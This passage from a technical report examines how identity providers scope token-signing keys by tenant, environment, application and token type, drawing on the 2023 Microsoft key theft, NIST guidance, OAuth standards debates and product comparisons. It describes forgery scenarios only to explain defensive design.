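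Pogorelec also writes that the guidance makes cloud providers responsible for protecting the signing keys and issuing the tokens, and customers responsible for configuring the services and managing access. A customer therefore usually cannot create a key boundary by itself. It has to choose a provider that offers one, pay for a separate instance, or run its own identity provider.

The guidance is voluntary, although according to the draft, government policy or a contract could make it binding. Mascellino reports that the guidance also covers the signed tokens that AI agents increasingly use to reach systems and data, but leaves the wider risks of giving agents such access for later guidelines to cover.

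The Cyber Safety Review Board had reached a similar view of key scope from the Microsoft case, writing that the holder of a valid signing key can reach anything "within that key's domain". Its recommendation to tie keys to individual customers would make that domain smaller. The Board interviewed other leading cloud providers and found that all the major ones had worked to address key theft in their system designs after the intrusions of 2009 and 2011. It concluded that Microsoft had not given this enough priority, and that controls other providers already had could have blocked or detected the 2023 intrusion.

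The Board gives the key's age as much weight as its reach. If Microsoft had kept rotating its consumer keys, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023, and the thief could not have used it to open consumer or enterprise mail. A correct check alone would still have left the consumer mail exposed. Narrow scope helps more than rotation when the thief uses the key before the next rotation.

### Why test keys are often easier to steal

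Separate keys for each environment matter most when some environments are less protected than others. Test environments usually have less protection because engineers need to change things quickly, inspect the memory of running programs and give contractors access. The data is also supposed to be artificial, so few people see a reason to spend money guarding it.

NIST's draft permits some of this difference. It sorts systems by the harm a breach would do. High-impact systems must keep their signing keys in hardware security modules, and moderate-impact systems must use some form of hardware protection. For low-impact systems, an agency may isolate keys in software, an approach Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe as more exposed to compromise and accidental leakage. A test environment with invented employees and salaries could reasonably belong in the lowest category.

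The category is right only as long as the key gives access to nothing else. Under the federal control behind the guidance, operators should protect a signing key in proportion to the systems it gives access to, so a test key that production accepts counts as a production key and needs the same hardware. Making production refuse the test key is generally much cheaper.

The same mechanism applied to Microsoft's consumer and enterprise systems, although both were in production. A key from the less protected consumer side was enough to open enterprise mail. After the intrusion, the Board reports, the company issued new consumer and enterprise keys from enterprise infrastructure that it considered safer.

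Production keys can also end up in a less guarded environment by accident, as Microsoft suspects happened to its stolen key. An operator that builds its test environment by copying the production servers takes a similar risk if the copy includes the private keys. Even if the two environments have different issuer names, a thief can take the key from the test copy and sign a token that names the production issuer. The operator should generate new keys for the copy before anyone uses it.

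### What happens when production trusts a test issuer

Even with different keys, a mistake in the settings can join two environments. Suppose an engineer wants to try a new version of organisation 17's payroll application in production using a test account. The engineer adds the test issuer to the application's trusted list and forgets to remove it:

```
trusted = {
  "https://login.example.com/org17":       production key set,
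  "https://login.test.example.com/org17":  test key set
}
```

The code still performs the correct check from the previous section. A thief could now proceed as follows:

1. The thief breaks into the test environment and copies organisation 17's test key from a server's disk.
2. The thief writes a token with the test issuer in `iss`, the finance director's identifier in `sub` and `org17-payroll` in `aud`, and signs it with the test key.
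3. The production application finds the test issuer on its list and fetches the test key set.
4. The signature, audience, type and expiry time all pass, so the application accepts the token.
5. The application looks up the user.

The outcome depends on step 5. If the application looks up users by issuer and subject together, as it should, it finds no finance director under the test issuer and might refuse access or create an empty account. If it looks up users by subject or email address alone, the thief gets the director's payslip. An application that takes roles from the token is at risk either way, because the thief can write "administrator" into the token and does not need an existing account.

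If a production application trusts a test issuer, it is exposed to everyone who controls accounts in the test environment, as well as to anyone who steals the issuer's key. Test environments often let engineers create any user they like. Anyone with that permission could create a user with the finance director's email address, log in normally and receive a genuine test token. If the production application identifies people by email, it would treat the holder of that token as the director.

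Different audience names, such as `org17-payroll-test`, would stop production from accepting ordinary test tokens, but not the thief in the example, who can write the production audience into a forged token. The dependable remedy is to keep test issuers out of production's trusted lists. An operator can enforce this when it installs an application by rejecting any production settings that contain a test address. This check is simple and does not rely on an engineer remembering to undo a temporary change.

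Trust in the opposite direction does less harm. If a test application accepts the production issuer, employees can log in to it with their normal accounts, and the production key stays in production. An intruder in the test application could still collect the production tokens that employees present and replay them against production until they expire. Different audience names do help here, because the intruder cannot change the audience in a genuine token.

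### Passwords and secrets that cross a boundary

Separate signing keys don't stop an intruder from moving between environments with stolen credentials, because this doesn't require forging a token. Engineers sometimes leave a production password or application secret in a test script. An intruder who finds it can present it to the production identity provider, which then signs a genuine token with the production key.

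The Cyber Safety Review Board mentions a later intrusion in which a group linked to Russian intelligence read the email of senior Microsoft staff. Microsoft disclosed the intrusion in January 2024 and said it began when the group guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant. Microsoft had given an application from that tenant extensive access to its corporate production environment, so the group could use the application to reach the mailboxes without a signing key.

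Microsoft has since set out to remove such connections, and reported in July 2026 that it had removed 1.4 million unused applications. The 98.7% figure for credential isolation in the previous section comes from this work and is not the share of signing keys confined to one tenant or cloud. Microsoft's announcement does not define the measure, so the other 1.3% could be harmless leftovers or could include a few credentials with wide access.

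The work is still needed alongside separate keys. If a test server holds an administrator's production password, the operator gains little by giving the test environment its own key. Microsoft advises its customers to inventory and classify every tenant. This would also help with signing keys, since nobody replaces the key or reviews the trusted issuers of a forgotten tenant.

### A company that is a single tenant

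Per-tenant keys protect a company from thefts of other tenants' keys, but they don't separate the company's own applications from one another. If a manufacturer has 300 applications in one Auth0 tenant, a thief with the tenant's key can forge tokens for every application that accepts them, from the canteen menu to the design files. The partition has worked as intended for the provider, because the theft affects only one of its thousands of tenants, but it may compromise everything the manufacturer keeps in that tenant.

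The company could put its design files in one tenant and everything else in another, each with its own key. But employees would dislike having two accounts, so the company might let the design tenant accept logins from the general one. This arrangement, called federation, can undo the separation.

Suppose a thief has the general tenant's key. The thief forges a token that names a senior designer and presents it to the design tenant's identity provider. The provider trusts the general tenant, so it accepts the forgery and issues a genuine token signed with the design tenant's key. Every design application then checks the new token correctly and lets the thief in, even though the design key never left its hardware and no application accepted a signature from the wrong key.

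NIST's draft requires a trust agreement for every federation between security domains, setting out what each side expects of the other's tokens. For the manufacturer, the most important term would be which users and applications the general tenant may vouch for. If these include the designers and their files, a thief with the general tenant's key can still reach those files. The company could instead make designers authenticate directly to the design tenant, with a separate account and a hardware security key. That is less convenient, but a token forged with the general tenant's key would not give the thief access to the designs.

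## Separate keys for each application and type of token

Even when every tenant has its own key, a thief who steals one tenant's key can open that tenant's email, payroll and storage applications. The operator can divide the keys further, either by application or by type of token, with one key for identity tokens and another for access tokens. The cryptography is no harder than for tenant keys, but each application must accept only the right keys from the identity provider, and the common standards provide no direct way to specify which ones those are.

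### Audience fields and audience keys

Every identity token names its audience in the `aud` field. A separate key for each application is still useful because it protects against different attackers than `aud` does.

Suppose an intruder controls organisation 17's email application and collects the tokens that employees present there. The intruder forwards the finance director's token to the payroll application, which reads `org17-email` in the `aud` field and rejects it. This check works even if the same key signs tokens for all three applications.

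An intruder who has that signing key can write a new token with `org17-payroll` in `aud`, and payroll will accept it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require an audience in every token and recommend an immediate security alert when the field is missing or wrong, but a forged token with the correct audience does not trigger that alert.

To limit what the forger can do, the operator needs a key that only one application accepts, which might be called an audience key. The table shows how the payroll application responds in each case.

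| Protection | Genuine email token | Forged payroll token, signed with the key used for email |
|---|---|---|
| One key for all applications, payroll checks `aud` | Rejected | Accepted |
| Separate keys, payroll ignores `aud` | Rejected | Rejected |
| Separate keys, payroll checks `aud` | Rejected | Rejected |

Giving each application its own key also stops genuine tokens from being reused at other applications, even those that don't check the audience. *You need multiple SAML IDP signing keys* (sec.today, 2020) makes this its main argument. The post is by an engineer who spent several years connecting outside applications to a company's SAML identity provider and found that far too many of them accepted assertions meant for a different application, as long as the right key had signed them. An employee with access only to a cat-picture service could therefore log in to payroll. Almost all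 of the applications did reject invalid signatures, so with separate keys, their signature checks would also reject assertions meant for other applications. The post gives no counts, but the reasoning is sound and applies even if no key is stolen.

Separate keys limit the damage when a single key leaks by itself, for example in a backup. If only the email key leaks, the thief can't use it to get into payroll. Separate keys don't help against a thief who has taken over the identity provider and can copy every key there. The same post's claim that multiple keys do not change the impact of a key theft is true in that case, but too broad as a general rule.

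The audience field is still worth checking because an administrator may enter the wrong key in an application's settings, and several services in the same application may share one key.

### One key set for every purpose

An issuer's discovery document has room for only one `jwks_uri`, the address of its key set. If organisation 17's issuer uses separate keys for identity tokens and access tokens, its key set might look like this, with the numbers left out:

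```
{ "keys": [
    { "kid": "id-1",      "kty": "RSA", "use": "sig", ... },
    { "kid": "access-1",  "kty": "RSA", "use": "sig", ... }
] }
```

A person can guess each key's purpose from its label, but the labels are arbitrary text that software does not interpret.

Annabelle Backman of Amazon Web Services raised this problem in January 2020 on the mailing list of the OAuth working group, which maintains the OAuth 2.0 standards. Mike Jones of Microsoft and Neil Madden of the identity company ForgeRock replied, and *Cryptographic hygiene and the limits of jwks_uri* (Madden, 2020) quotes the whole exchange. Backman pointed out that the group's drafts encouraged separate keys for different kinds of token, but that its discovery format made this "difficult to impossible". She called the result a "ticking time bomb" because an operator could work hard to separate its keys without noticing that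 the separation had no effect.

In her example, the identity provider consists of several small services. One makes identity tokens, another makes access tokens, and each has its own private key. On the invented platform, an attack would go like this:

1. An intruder breaks into the identity-token service and copies the private key labelled `id-1`.
2. The intruder writes an access token for organisation 17's storage application, with the correct issuer, audience and type, and puts `id-1` in the `kid` field.
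3. The storage application looks for `id-1` in the issuer's key set and finds it.
4. The signature matches, so the application accepts the token.

The storage application did the check correctly. It used only the issuer's own keys, and `id-1` is one of them.

### The replies, tested against a stolen key

Jones first mentioned the `use` field, which can separate signing keys from encryption keys. The field doesn't help separate keys for different applications or types of token, because those keys all sign tokens.

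He also suggested the `typ` header, which gives the token's type. An application that expects an access token can then refuse an identity token signed with the same key. Backman answered that the intruder in her example makes a well-formed access token and can fill in `typ` correctly too. Like `aud`, `typ` restricts only genuine tokens.

Jones saw no danger in using one key for closely related operations. He worried about unrelated applications that share a key and do not check `typ`, and proposed separate key sets for them, each with its own setting in place of `jwks_uri`. Separate key sets do limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. For example, if the discovery document had a setting called `access_token_jwks_uri` and the storage application read only that key set, it would not find `id-1` there and would reject the forged token.

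Existing software reads `jwks_uri` and doesn't support the new setting. If the operator removes `access-1` from the old key set, older applications will reject every genuine access token. Leaving both keys there keeps those applications working, but they will also still accept the forgery. An operator that wants to avoid an outage will probably leave both keys in the old set until the last application has switched to the new setting.

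Madden proposed two things. One was a list of permitted key identifiers in the discovery document. His example concerned encryption, but a signing version could read:

```
"access_token_signing_kids": ["access-1"]
```

With this list, the storage application refuses a token labelled `id-1`. If the thief labels it `access-1` instead, the signature check fails. Applications would still need to download only one key set. However, older software would ignore the list, and nobody would notice because every genuine token would still pass.

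His other proposal was to keep the private keys away from the services that make tokens. These services would send each token to an internal signing service, which would check whether the caller may have that type of token signed. An intruder in the identity-token service could still get false identity tokens signed, but could not copy a key or get an access token signed. Applications need no changes, so an operator can adopt this alone.

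The signing service limits what a compromised component can request. It doesn't protect against misuse of a key that has already leaked, because a thief with a copy can sign tokens on another computer without contacting the service. Madden wrote that the idea was not a perfect solution. He offered it to show that operators could solve some of the problem without a new standard. He thought that OAuth had always been based on the assumption that an identity provider is a single system whose parts trust one another. He wrote that the group might have to revisit quite a lot if that assumption no longer holds.

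### What the standards say now

The argument resumed in March 2020, when the working group reviewed a draft standard format for access tokens. The draft allowed an identity provider to use different keys for identity tokens and access tokens. Its author, Vittorio Bertocci of Auth0, at first saw no problem with this. He argued that applications already accept any key in the set, since the set often contains both the current key and the next one. An operator could still have reasons to use different keys, such as forensics or separate replacement schedules.

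Backman (2020), in *WGLC on "JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens"*, replied that this removed one of the main reasons for separating keys, since each key would still be valid for both kinds of token. Another participant asked whether the `kid` label could settle this. It cannot, because it only identifies the key the signer used, and the application still can't tell from it whether that key was the right one. Bertocci then read the January exchange and was persuaded. He concluded that no simple mechanism would fit existing systems, and that the group could either tell operators to stop using several keys or warn them that using several keys would not create a security boundary.

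The group chose to put the warning in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (RFC 9068; Bertocci, 2021), which still permits separate keys but says operators cannot rely on them to limit the damage from a leak. An application has to accept a signature from any key the issuer publishes, so an attacker "just needs to compromise any key among the ones published". The standard also requires applications to check `typ` and `aud`, so that they reject genuine tokens used in the wrong place.

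As a workaround, Backman had suggested that an identity provider could publish its access-token keys through its OAuth discovery document and its identity-token keys through its OpenID Connect discovery document. The finished standard requires the values in the two documents to be consistent, which seems to rule this out for a single issuer.

The general best-practice guide for JWTs is more encouraging about separate keys, perhaps too much so. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 8725 in February 2020, with a section on keeping the validation rules for different kinds of token mutually exclusive. A revision is under way. In the draft of August 2026, Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2026), in *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*, list six ways to stop one kind of token from passing as another:

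| Method | Effect on someone with the key for another kind of token |
|---|---|
| Different `typ` values | None, the thief writes the expected type |
| Different required claims | None, the thief writes the claims |
| Different required header fields | None, the thief writes the header |
| Different `aud` values | None, the thief writes the audience |
| Different keys | Stops the thief if the application knows which key goes with which kind of token |
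| Different issuers | Stops the thief if each issuer has its own key and publishes no other |

The right-hand column shows how well each method protects against key theft, but Sheffer and colleagues wrote the list to prevent the misuse of genuine tokens. All six methods can work for that purpose, and Sheffer and colleagues recommend explicit types for new kinds of token. But under "different keys" they write that the keys for one kind of token will fail to validate other kinds. This is true only if the application has a separate list of keys for each kind, and the section does not repeat Bertocci's warning that standard discovery provides only one list.

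The draft does require applications to verify that a token's key belongs to the issuer named in the token. An operator can therefore give each application its own issuer, such as `https://login.example.com/org17/payroll`, with its own discovery document and key set. Any library that performs this check correctly will keep the applications' keys separate without new settings or extensions. The operator is in effect treating each application as a small tenant. Employees can still log in once, because one login page can serve all the issuers.

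Separate keys also work for types of token, but the benefit is likely to be smaller. A thief with only the identity-token key could still log in to storage as the finance director and read the files without forging an access token. Some applications also exchange one kind of token for another, as Outlook Web Access did in the Microsoft intrusion, which lets a thief with the key for one kind obtain the other as well.

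### How identity products divide keys by application

Transmit Security's identity platform, Mosaic, can use a separate issuer for each application in this way. By default, one tenant-wide key signs the tokens for all of a tenant's applications. According to Transmit Security's *Manage token signing keys*, a customer can give an application its own key, but must first give the application its own domain. Standard validation libraries then work unchanged. The customer has to rotate application keys by hand. These keys also support only the RS256 signature method, so customers that must comply with the stricter FAPI profile, which requires PS256, must keep using the tenant-wide key.

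An application that switches to its own key remains exposed to a theft of the tenant-wide key until the customer disables the tenant-wide key for that application. Each key has one of three statuses. A "signing" key signs new tokens, a "validating" key remains in the published set so that tokens issued earlier still pass, and a "disabled" key is no longer accepted. Transmit Security advises customers to set the tenant-wide key to "validating" when they introduce the new one. Mosaic then stops signing the application's tokens with the tenant-wide key, but a thief who has a copy can still sign tokens that pass validation. The company also suggests using the tenant-wide key temporarily during later changes, which would expose the application again each time.

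Customers can supply their own application key, which Transmit Security says never leaves their control. This seems inconsistent with the procedure, in which the customer uploads the key to Mosaic. Someone could then steal the key from at least two places, unless the customer destroys the original.

SAML makes separate keys easier. An administrator usually sets up each connection individually and gives the application the certificate it should trust. If payroll receives only the payroll certificate, it has no list from which to pick the wrong one. (An application that instead downloads metadata containing several certificates has the same problem as one that reads a shared key set.)

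When sec.today published its comparison in March 2020, Microsoft's Entra ID, then called Azure Active Directory, was the only major hosted service that by default generated a new SAML key for every application an administrator added. Okta, PingOne and OneLogin used one key for all applications unless the customer arranged otherwise, and Google's service and Auth0 offered no alternative to a shared key. The advice on using different keys for different applications in the manual for Shibboleth, an identity provider popular with universities, was "don't", although the engineer had got it to work by generating the settings with a script. These products may have changed since.

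The SAML keys do not cover Entra's OpenID Connect logins, where many applications use common keys. Microsoft documents a way to give an application its own key for these logins too. The application adds its identifier to the discovery address, and the returned document points to that application's key information. This is close to what Jones proposed and has the same weakness, since a library that does not add the identifier will fetch the common keys.

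Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, uses separate keys for each realm, its name for a tenant. Users in the project's forum discussion *Use different signing key and certificate pairs per configured client or IDP* report that Keycloak signs the tokens for all OpenID Connect applications, the SAML assertions, and its own requests to outside identity providers with a single realm key. The 2020 comparison reports that Keycloak creates a new key for each SAML application. The most likely explanation is that this key signs requests the application sends, while Keycloak signs its own assertions with the realm key. The users' account is more detailed and fits the code one of them quotes.

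These users wanted separate keys for practical reasons. One had to connect to an outside provider that required a certificate from a recognised authority, and changing the realm key would have disrupted applications that the user did not control. Creating a realm for each connection would have worked, but another user objected that one product could not function reliably across several realms. A third replaced Keycloak's key-selection component with a modified copy that looks for a key in the application's settings before falling back on the realm key. Someone has to compare the copy with the original at every new release. For OpenID Connect, the modification would also run into Backman's problem. If the operator adds the application's key to the realm's published set, every other application in the realm accepts it too.

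The following table compares the arrangements for SAML, except for Mosaic, where it concerns OpenID Connect tokens.

| Product | Who shares a key by default | Separate key for an application |
|---|---|---|
| Entra ID (2020) | Nobody | Automatic |
| Mosaic | All applications of a tenant | Optional, needs its own domain |
| Okta, PingOne, OneLogin (2020) | All applications of a customer | Optional |
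| Keycloak | All applications of a realm | Only by modifying the software |
| AD FS (2020) | All applications on the installation | Not available |

Making separate keys the default probably matters more than offering them as an option. An administrator connecting a new application is usually under pressure to get logins working, and a shared key works immediately.

### AD FS and the shared certificate

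The signing certificates stolen in the SolarWinds compromise came from Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS). According to sec.today, AD FS as of Windows Server 2019 could not use different signing certificates for different applications. An administrator could add a second certificate, but only to replace the first. If a company's applications all trust one key, a thief who steals it can forge tokens for all of them.

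Someone who obtains the certificate's private key can therefore impersonate any user at every application that trusts the installation. Security researchers call this attack golden SAML. If the company also uses AD FS to log employees in to a cloud service, the thief can access that service too.

An administrator could run a separate AD FS installation for each application, each with its own certificate. The 2020 post dismisses this because of the work and the Windows licences it would require. That seems right for fifty applications. A company could more plausibly run two installations, one for the few applications where a thief could do serious harm and one for everything else. A thief who stole the general installation's certificate could not use it to get into the sensitive applications, provided they do not accept logins from the general installation.

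### A symmetric secret for each pair

Symmetric signing uses one secret both to make and to check tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that it limits the damage from a theft only if each pair of identity provider and application has its own secret. If organisation 17's three applications shared a secret, an intruder in the email application could forge logins to payroll.

A secret that the identity provider shares with only one application is automatically an audience key. Payroll has one secret for this identity provider and no list of other keys it might accept by mistake, so the `jwks_uri` problem does not arise. OpenID Connect already allows this for identity tokens, using the password with which the application authenticates to the identity provider as the shared secret.

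However, the secret can also be stolen from the application. An intruder who breaks into payroll can copy it and forge payroll logins for any employee. Forged logins add little while the intruder controls payroll, but the copied secret remains useful after the company has repaired payroll, until someone changes the secret. The invented platform would have 600 secrets, each stored in two places. Galluzzo and Regenscheid object that symmetric signing complicates rotation, scales poorly and requires more protection for keys, and they seem right for a platform of this size.

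### Keys derived by date, region and service

Amazon Web Services uses symmetric keys in a way that avoids storing a separate secret for every purpose. Its Signature Version 4 starts from a customer's secret access key and derives narrower keys from it with HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a value of fixed length. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly work back from the result to the key. For a request to the storage service S3 in Ireland on 5 December 2026, the steps are:

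```
date_key    = HMAC("AWS4" + secret access key, "20261205")
region_key  = HMAC(date_key,    "eu-west-1")
service_key = HMAC(region_key,  "s3")
signing_key = HMAC(service_key, "aws4_request")

signature   = HMAC(signing_key, time + scope + hash of the request)
```

The last line is simplified. The scope repeats the date, region and service to identify the derived key the server should use. The server computes the signature itself and compares it with the one it received. For this it needs only the signing key for that date, region and service, so Amazon does not have to give every server the customer's secret.

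This scheme signs requests and not tokens. No identity provider issues a statement about a user. The caller signs each request directly, and Amazon looks up what that caller may do. Galluzzo and Regenscheid leave such request authentication outside the scope of their controls. The scheme is still a clear example of how derivation limits a theft:

| Value stolen | Requests the thief can sign as that caller |
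|---|---|
| Signing key or service key | S3 in Ireland, dated 5 December |
| Region key | Any service in Ireland, dated 5 December |
| Date key | Any service in any region, dated 5 December |
| Secret access key | Any service in any region, on any date until the customer revokes it |

Each derivation step narrows what a stolen key can sign, and a thief cannot recover the earlier keys from a derived one. But a thief who steals the secret access key can derive the key for any date, region and service, because the calculation is public. Derivation therefore limits the loss when keys are stolen from systems that hold only derived keys.

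An identity provider could use the same method for the pairwise secrets above, for example by computing payroll's secret as `HMAC(root, "org17-payroll")`. It would then store one value instead of 600, but anyone who stole that value could compute every secret on the platform. The operator in the previous section avoided this risk by generating each tenant's key from fresh random numbers. An operator that does use a root could reduce the risk by keeping it offline and giving each signing server only the derived secrets for the applications it serves. An intruder on payroll's signing server would then get only payroll's secrets.

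## When one break-in takes many keys

If an operator generates every key from fresh random numbers, nobody can calculate one key from another, but a thief may still be able to copy them all at once. On the invented platform, the 200 tenant keys could sit in one database, on servers that one team maintains, and one backup job could copy them all every night. The damage from a break-in then depends on how much of this system the intruder can access and whether they can copy the keys or only use them.

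### Using a key without taking it

Galluzzo and Regenscheid distinguish the theft of signing keys from the exposure of signing functions. An attacker who copies a key can forge tokens on any computer. An attacker who only gains access to the signing functions has to send every token to the signing service, but the resulting signatures are just as valid.

In 2012, intruders got Adobe's signature on malicious programs, according to the company's statement in SANS Internet Storm Center's *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*. They broke into one Adobe machine and moved from there to a build server, which turns source code into finished programs. The server's only right over the keys was to request signatures from Adobe's code-signing service, and the intruders used it to get the malicious programs signed. Adobe found that the private key had never left its hardware security module.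 A service that signs tokens instead of software can fail in the same way.

An intruder can still do less with access to the signing functions than with a copy of the key. That access ends when the operator shuts down the account or server the intruder used, and each request can leave a log entry. But tokens already collected stay valid until they expire, and an intruder who can choose the expiry date could set it ten years ahead. The operator may then have to withdraw the key even though nobody copied it, much as Adobe revoked its certificate.

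The signing service can prevent such requests by filling in the issuer and expiry time itself. The software in front of the hardware module has to do this, because the module usually receives only the token's hash, which does not reveal what the token contains.

### What 200 separate keys may still share

| What the keys share | What an intruder there gets |
|---|---|
| Signing service | Signatures with every key the service may use, and copies of any keys it holds in memory or on disk |
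| Hardware module | Usually no copies, but signatures with every key for which the intruder has credentials |
| Backups | Copies of all keys in the backup, if the intruder can decrypt it |
| Administrators | Signatures with all keys, and copies if administrators can export keys |
| Deployment pipeline | Signatures with every key used by the altered software, and copies if that software can read the keys |

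An intruder gets a single key from a narrower leak, such as a password that opens only organisation 17's key store.

The signing service is the easiest of these to overlook. In a sample text for auditors, Abuhakmeh describes a setup in which each tenant's keys are kept in a separate vault in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Only that tenant's issuer can access the vault, through an account that the cloud platform manages. Someone who steals the credentials for one vault gets only that tenant's keys. But Abuhakmeh also says all the issuers run on a single deployment of the software. That deployment must be able to sign for all 200 tenants, so an intruder who controls it can do the same.

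Permissions can also undo the separation between keys inside a hardware module. Microsoft's *Secure your Azure Managed HSM deployment* explains that an administrator can give a program a role over one key, such as `/keys/org17`, or over all of them with `/keys`. The broader role saves work whenever a new tenant joins, but it lets anyone who takes over the program use every key.

The modules may serve many customers. According to Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM*, one hardware adapter can hold dozens of partitions, each with its own credentials, storage and access rules. Microsoft owns the adapter and can create, resize and delete partitions, but it cannot read the keys in them. An intruder with the owner's credentials could therefore make many customers' keys unusable but could not copy them.

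Those partitions still depend on shared software. Only Microsoft's service code can reach a customer's partition, and it runs in an enclave, a part of the processor's memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. One code-signing key identifies this code for all customers. Someone who could sign altered code with that key and install it could probably use keys in every partition. Only the Managed HSM team may use the code-signing key, which Microsoft stores in the same service as the Windows code-signing key.

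### Backups and administrators

A full backup of a Managed HSM contains every key and the list of who may use each one. Someone who copies the backup cannot read it without the security domain, a package of credentials for rebuilding the module. The customer encrypts this package so that several people must cooperate to open it. Microsoft recommends using at least three key pairs to encrypt it, stored on offline drives in separate safes.

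The method, Shamir's secret sharing, is simple for two people out of three. Suppose the secret is 7. The operator picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Each person gets one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of them can reconstruct the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone has a single point, and lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. (The real scheme does the arithmetic with remainders, so that even the size of a point gives nothing away.)

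A thief who obtains the backup, the security domain and enough of the key pairs can restore all the keys to a new module. The keys never leave hardware in readable form, but the thief controls the new module and can use it to sign tokens without leaving a trace in the operator's logs. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore require the same protection for backup copies as for keys in use. They also require operators to destroy the backup copies of retired keys.

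An administrator account can expose all the keys at once. A Managed HSM belongs to the customer's Entra tenant, and the tenant's most senior administrators can change who may use its keys. A thief who takes over one of their accounts can give their own program the right to sign with all 200 keys. Abuhakmeh lists insiders with operator access among the threats that using separate issuers does not address.

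If the invented platform's engineers log in to the key store through the platform's own identity provider, a thief who steals the key for their accounts can forge an administrator's login, open the store and use all the other keys. The operator can avoid this by having key administrators log in through a separate identity provider whose keys are kept elsewhere, and by requiring a second person to approve any change.

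### Duende's 200-tenant comparison

Abuhakmeh compares a shared key with separate keys using an example of 200 tenants. Theft of the shared key exposes all 200, while theft of tenant 47's own key exposes only that tenant. He estimates that recovery would take hours to days with a shared key and minutes to hours with separate ones.

The comparison is correct for a thief who takes exactly one key. It doesn't account for how often a thief takes only one key or how often a thief takes the whole key store. The calculations below are this report's own and use invented probabilities.

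Suppose first that thefts are independent, as in the earlier calculation for tenant keys, but that each key has a 1% chance of theft per year. Both designs again have the same expected number of exposed tenants, 2 per year. Separate keys raise the annual chance of at least one theft from 1% to about 87%, but cut the chance of exposing all 200 tenants from 1% to effectively zero.

Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance per year of one theft from the whole platform, however many keys it has. A fraction *f* of thefts takes every key in the store, and the rest take one key. With separate keys, the average theft exposes 200*f* + (1 − *f*) tenants, so the expected number per year is

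0.01 × (200*f* + 1 − *f*).

| Fraction of thefts that take the whole store | Expected tenants exposed, shared key | Expected tenants exposed, separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 2 | about 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

Abuhakmeh's ratio of 200 to 1 corresponds to the top row. If one theft in ten takes the whole store, the ratio falls to about 10 to 1. In that row, whole-store thefts account for 0.2 of the 0.21 tenants expected to be exposed. They make up more than half of the expected loss once *f* exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. An operator that already has a key for each tenant should therefore usually work next on protecting the common store rather than dividing the keys further.

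The two calculations give different results even when no thief takes the whole store. Separate keys leave the expected loss at 2 in the first and cut it to 0.01 in the second, because only the first assumes that small leaks become more frequent as the operator adds keys. Leaks do become more frequent if people handle each key by hand. Microsoft's *Secure Identities*, a paper on the company's response to the 2023 theft, describes how an engineer created the stolen key in 2016 by running a command on a secure workstation and then placing the private key in encrypted storage. Doing this for 200 keys means 200 chances to save one in the wrong place. Holding more keys doesn't make a server crash more often, however, so leaks from crashes don't become more frequent. Automating key handling therefore brings a platform closer to the second calculation.

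The fraction *f* is hard to estimate because victims often cannot establish what a thief took. In the Microsoft case, it is still unresolved whether the group had other keys. The fraction is probably higher when a skilled intruder steals keys than when keys leak by accident. Microsoft wrote in July 2026 that the most serious security failures rarely come from one missing control, and that determined attackers chain several weaknesses together. An attacker who can do that is unlikely to take only one tenant's key if the others are stored in the same place.

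### When separate keys reduce the harm

Separate keys help most against leaks that expose one key at a time. The operator can also limit larger leaks by loading only some of the keys on each signing server. A snapshot of a server's memory exposes all 200 keys if the server loads them all when it starts, but only 20 if it loads just the keys for 20 tenants.

Separate keys also help when harm grows faster than the number of tenants. Suppose a response team needs one day per tenant to find and undo what a thief did. If one tenant is exposed, it waits one day. If 200 are exposed at once, the first waits one day and the last waits 200, for a total of 20,100 tenant-days of waiting. At a 1% yearly chance of theft, a shared key causes an expected 201 tenant-days of waiting per year. Separate keys cause about 2 if the thefts are independent and happen at different times, or about 20 under the other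 calculation with *f* = 0.1.

Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of tenants exposed. A spy has limited time to read stolen mail, and the group that could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox in 2023 chose 22 organisations. Separate keys protect a target chosen this way, such as the defence contractor in the earlier example, only if its own key is harder to steal.

A third case is a valuable tenant whose key gets better protection than the rest. Suppose exposing the contractor does 200 units of harm, and exposing each of the other 199 tenants does 1 unit. With a 1% yearly chance of a theft that exposes every tenant, the expected harm is 0.01 × 399, or about 4 units a year. Giving all 200 tenants separate keys in the same store changes nothing if every thief takes the whole store. If the operator instead moves the contractor's key to a separate store with a 0.1% yearly chance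 of theft, the expected harm falls by almost half, to 0.001 × 200 + 0.01 × 199, or about 2.2 units a year, even though a single theft can still expose all the other tenants.

Protecting a single shared key equally well would reduce the harm further, to 0.4 units, so an operator that can do this should. But a shared key is harder to protect, because the login servers of all 200 tenants need to use it and an attacker could reach it through any of them. Only the contractor's login servers need to use the contractor's key.

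### From separate records to separate administrators

Custody is control over where keys are kept and who can use them. An operator can separate it in several steps. The table applies when each credential for a vault or module partition covers one tenant and administrators cannot copy keys out of a module.

| How the operator keeps the keys | Leaked credential for the key store | Intruder in a signing server | Intruder with an administrator's account |
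|---|---|---|---|
| Separate records in one database | All keys | All keys | All keys |
| Separate vaults, one signing service | One key | All keys | All keys |
| Separate module partitions, one signing service | Signatures with one key | Signatures with all keys | Signatures with all keys |
| Separate partitions and signing services, same administrators | Signatures with one key | Signatures with one key | Signatures with all keys |
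| Separate modules, signing services and administrators | Signatures with one key | Signatures with one key | Signatures with one key |

Microsoft advises customers to use a separate vault for each application, region and environment, because an attack on one vault may reach every secret in it. Customers with many vaults still need common rules for network access, logging and permissions, and Microsoft's *Multitenancy and Azure Key Vault* suggests an automatic policy tool to check them. This is sensible, but a mistake in the standard settings weakens every vault at once, and an intruder who can change those settings can do the same.

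Even with the arrangement in the bottom row, one break-in can compromise every signing server if a single deployment pipeline installs their software, because an intruder can add a few lines of code to the next version. The operator can reduce this risk by installing new versions on one tenant's servers first and waiting before updating the rest. The delay helps only if somebody examines the change or notices the false tokens in the meantime.

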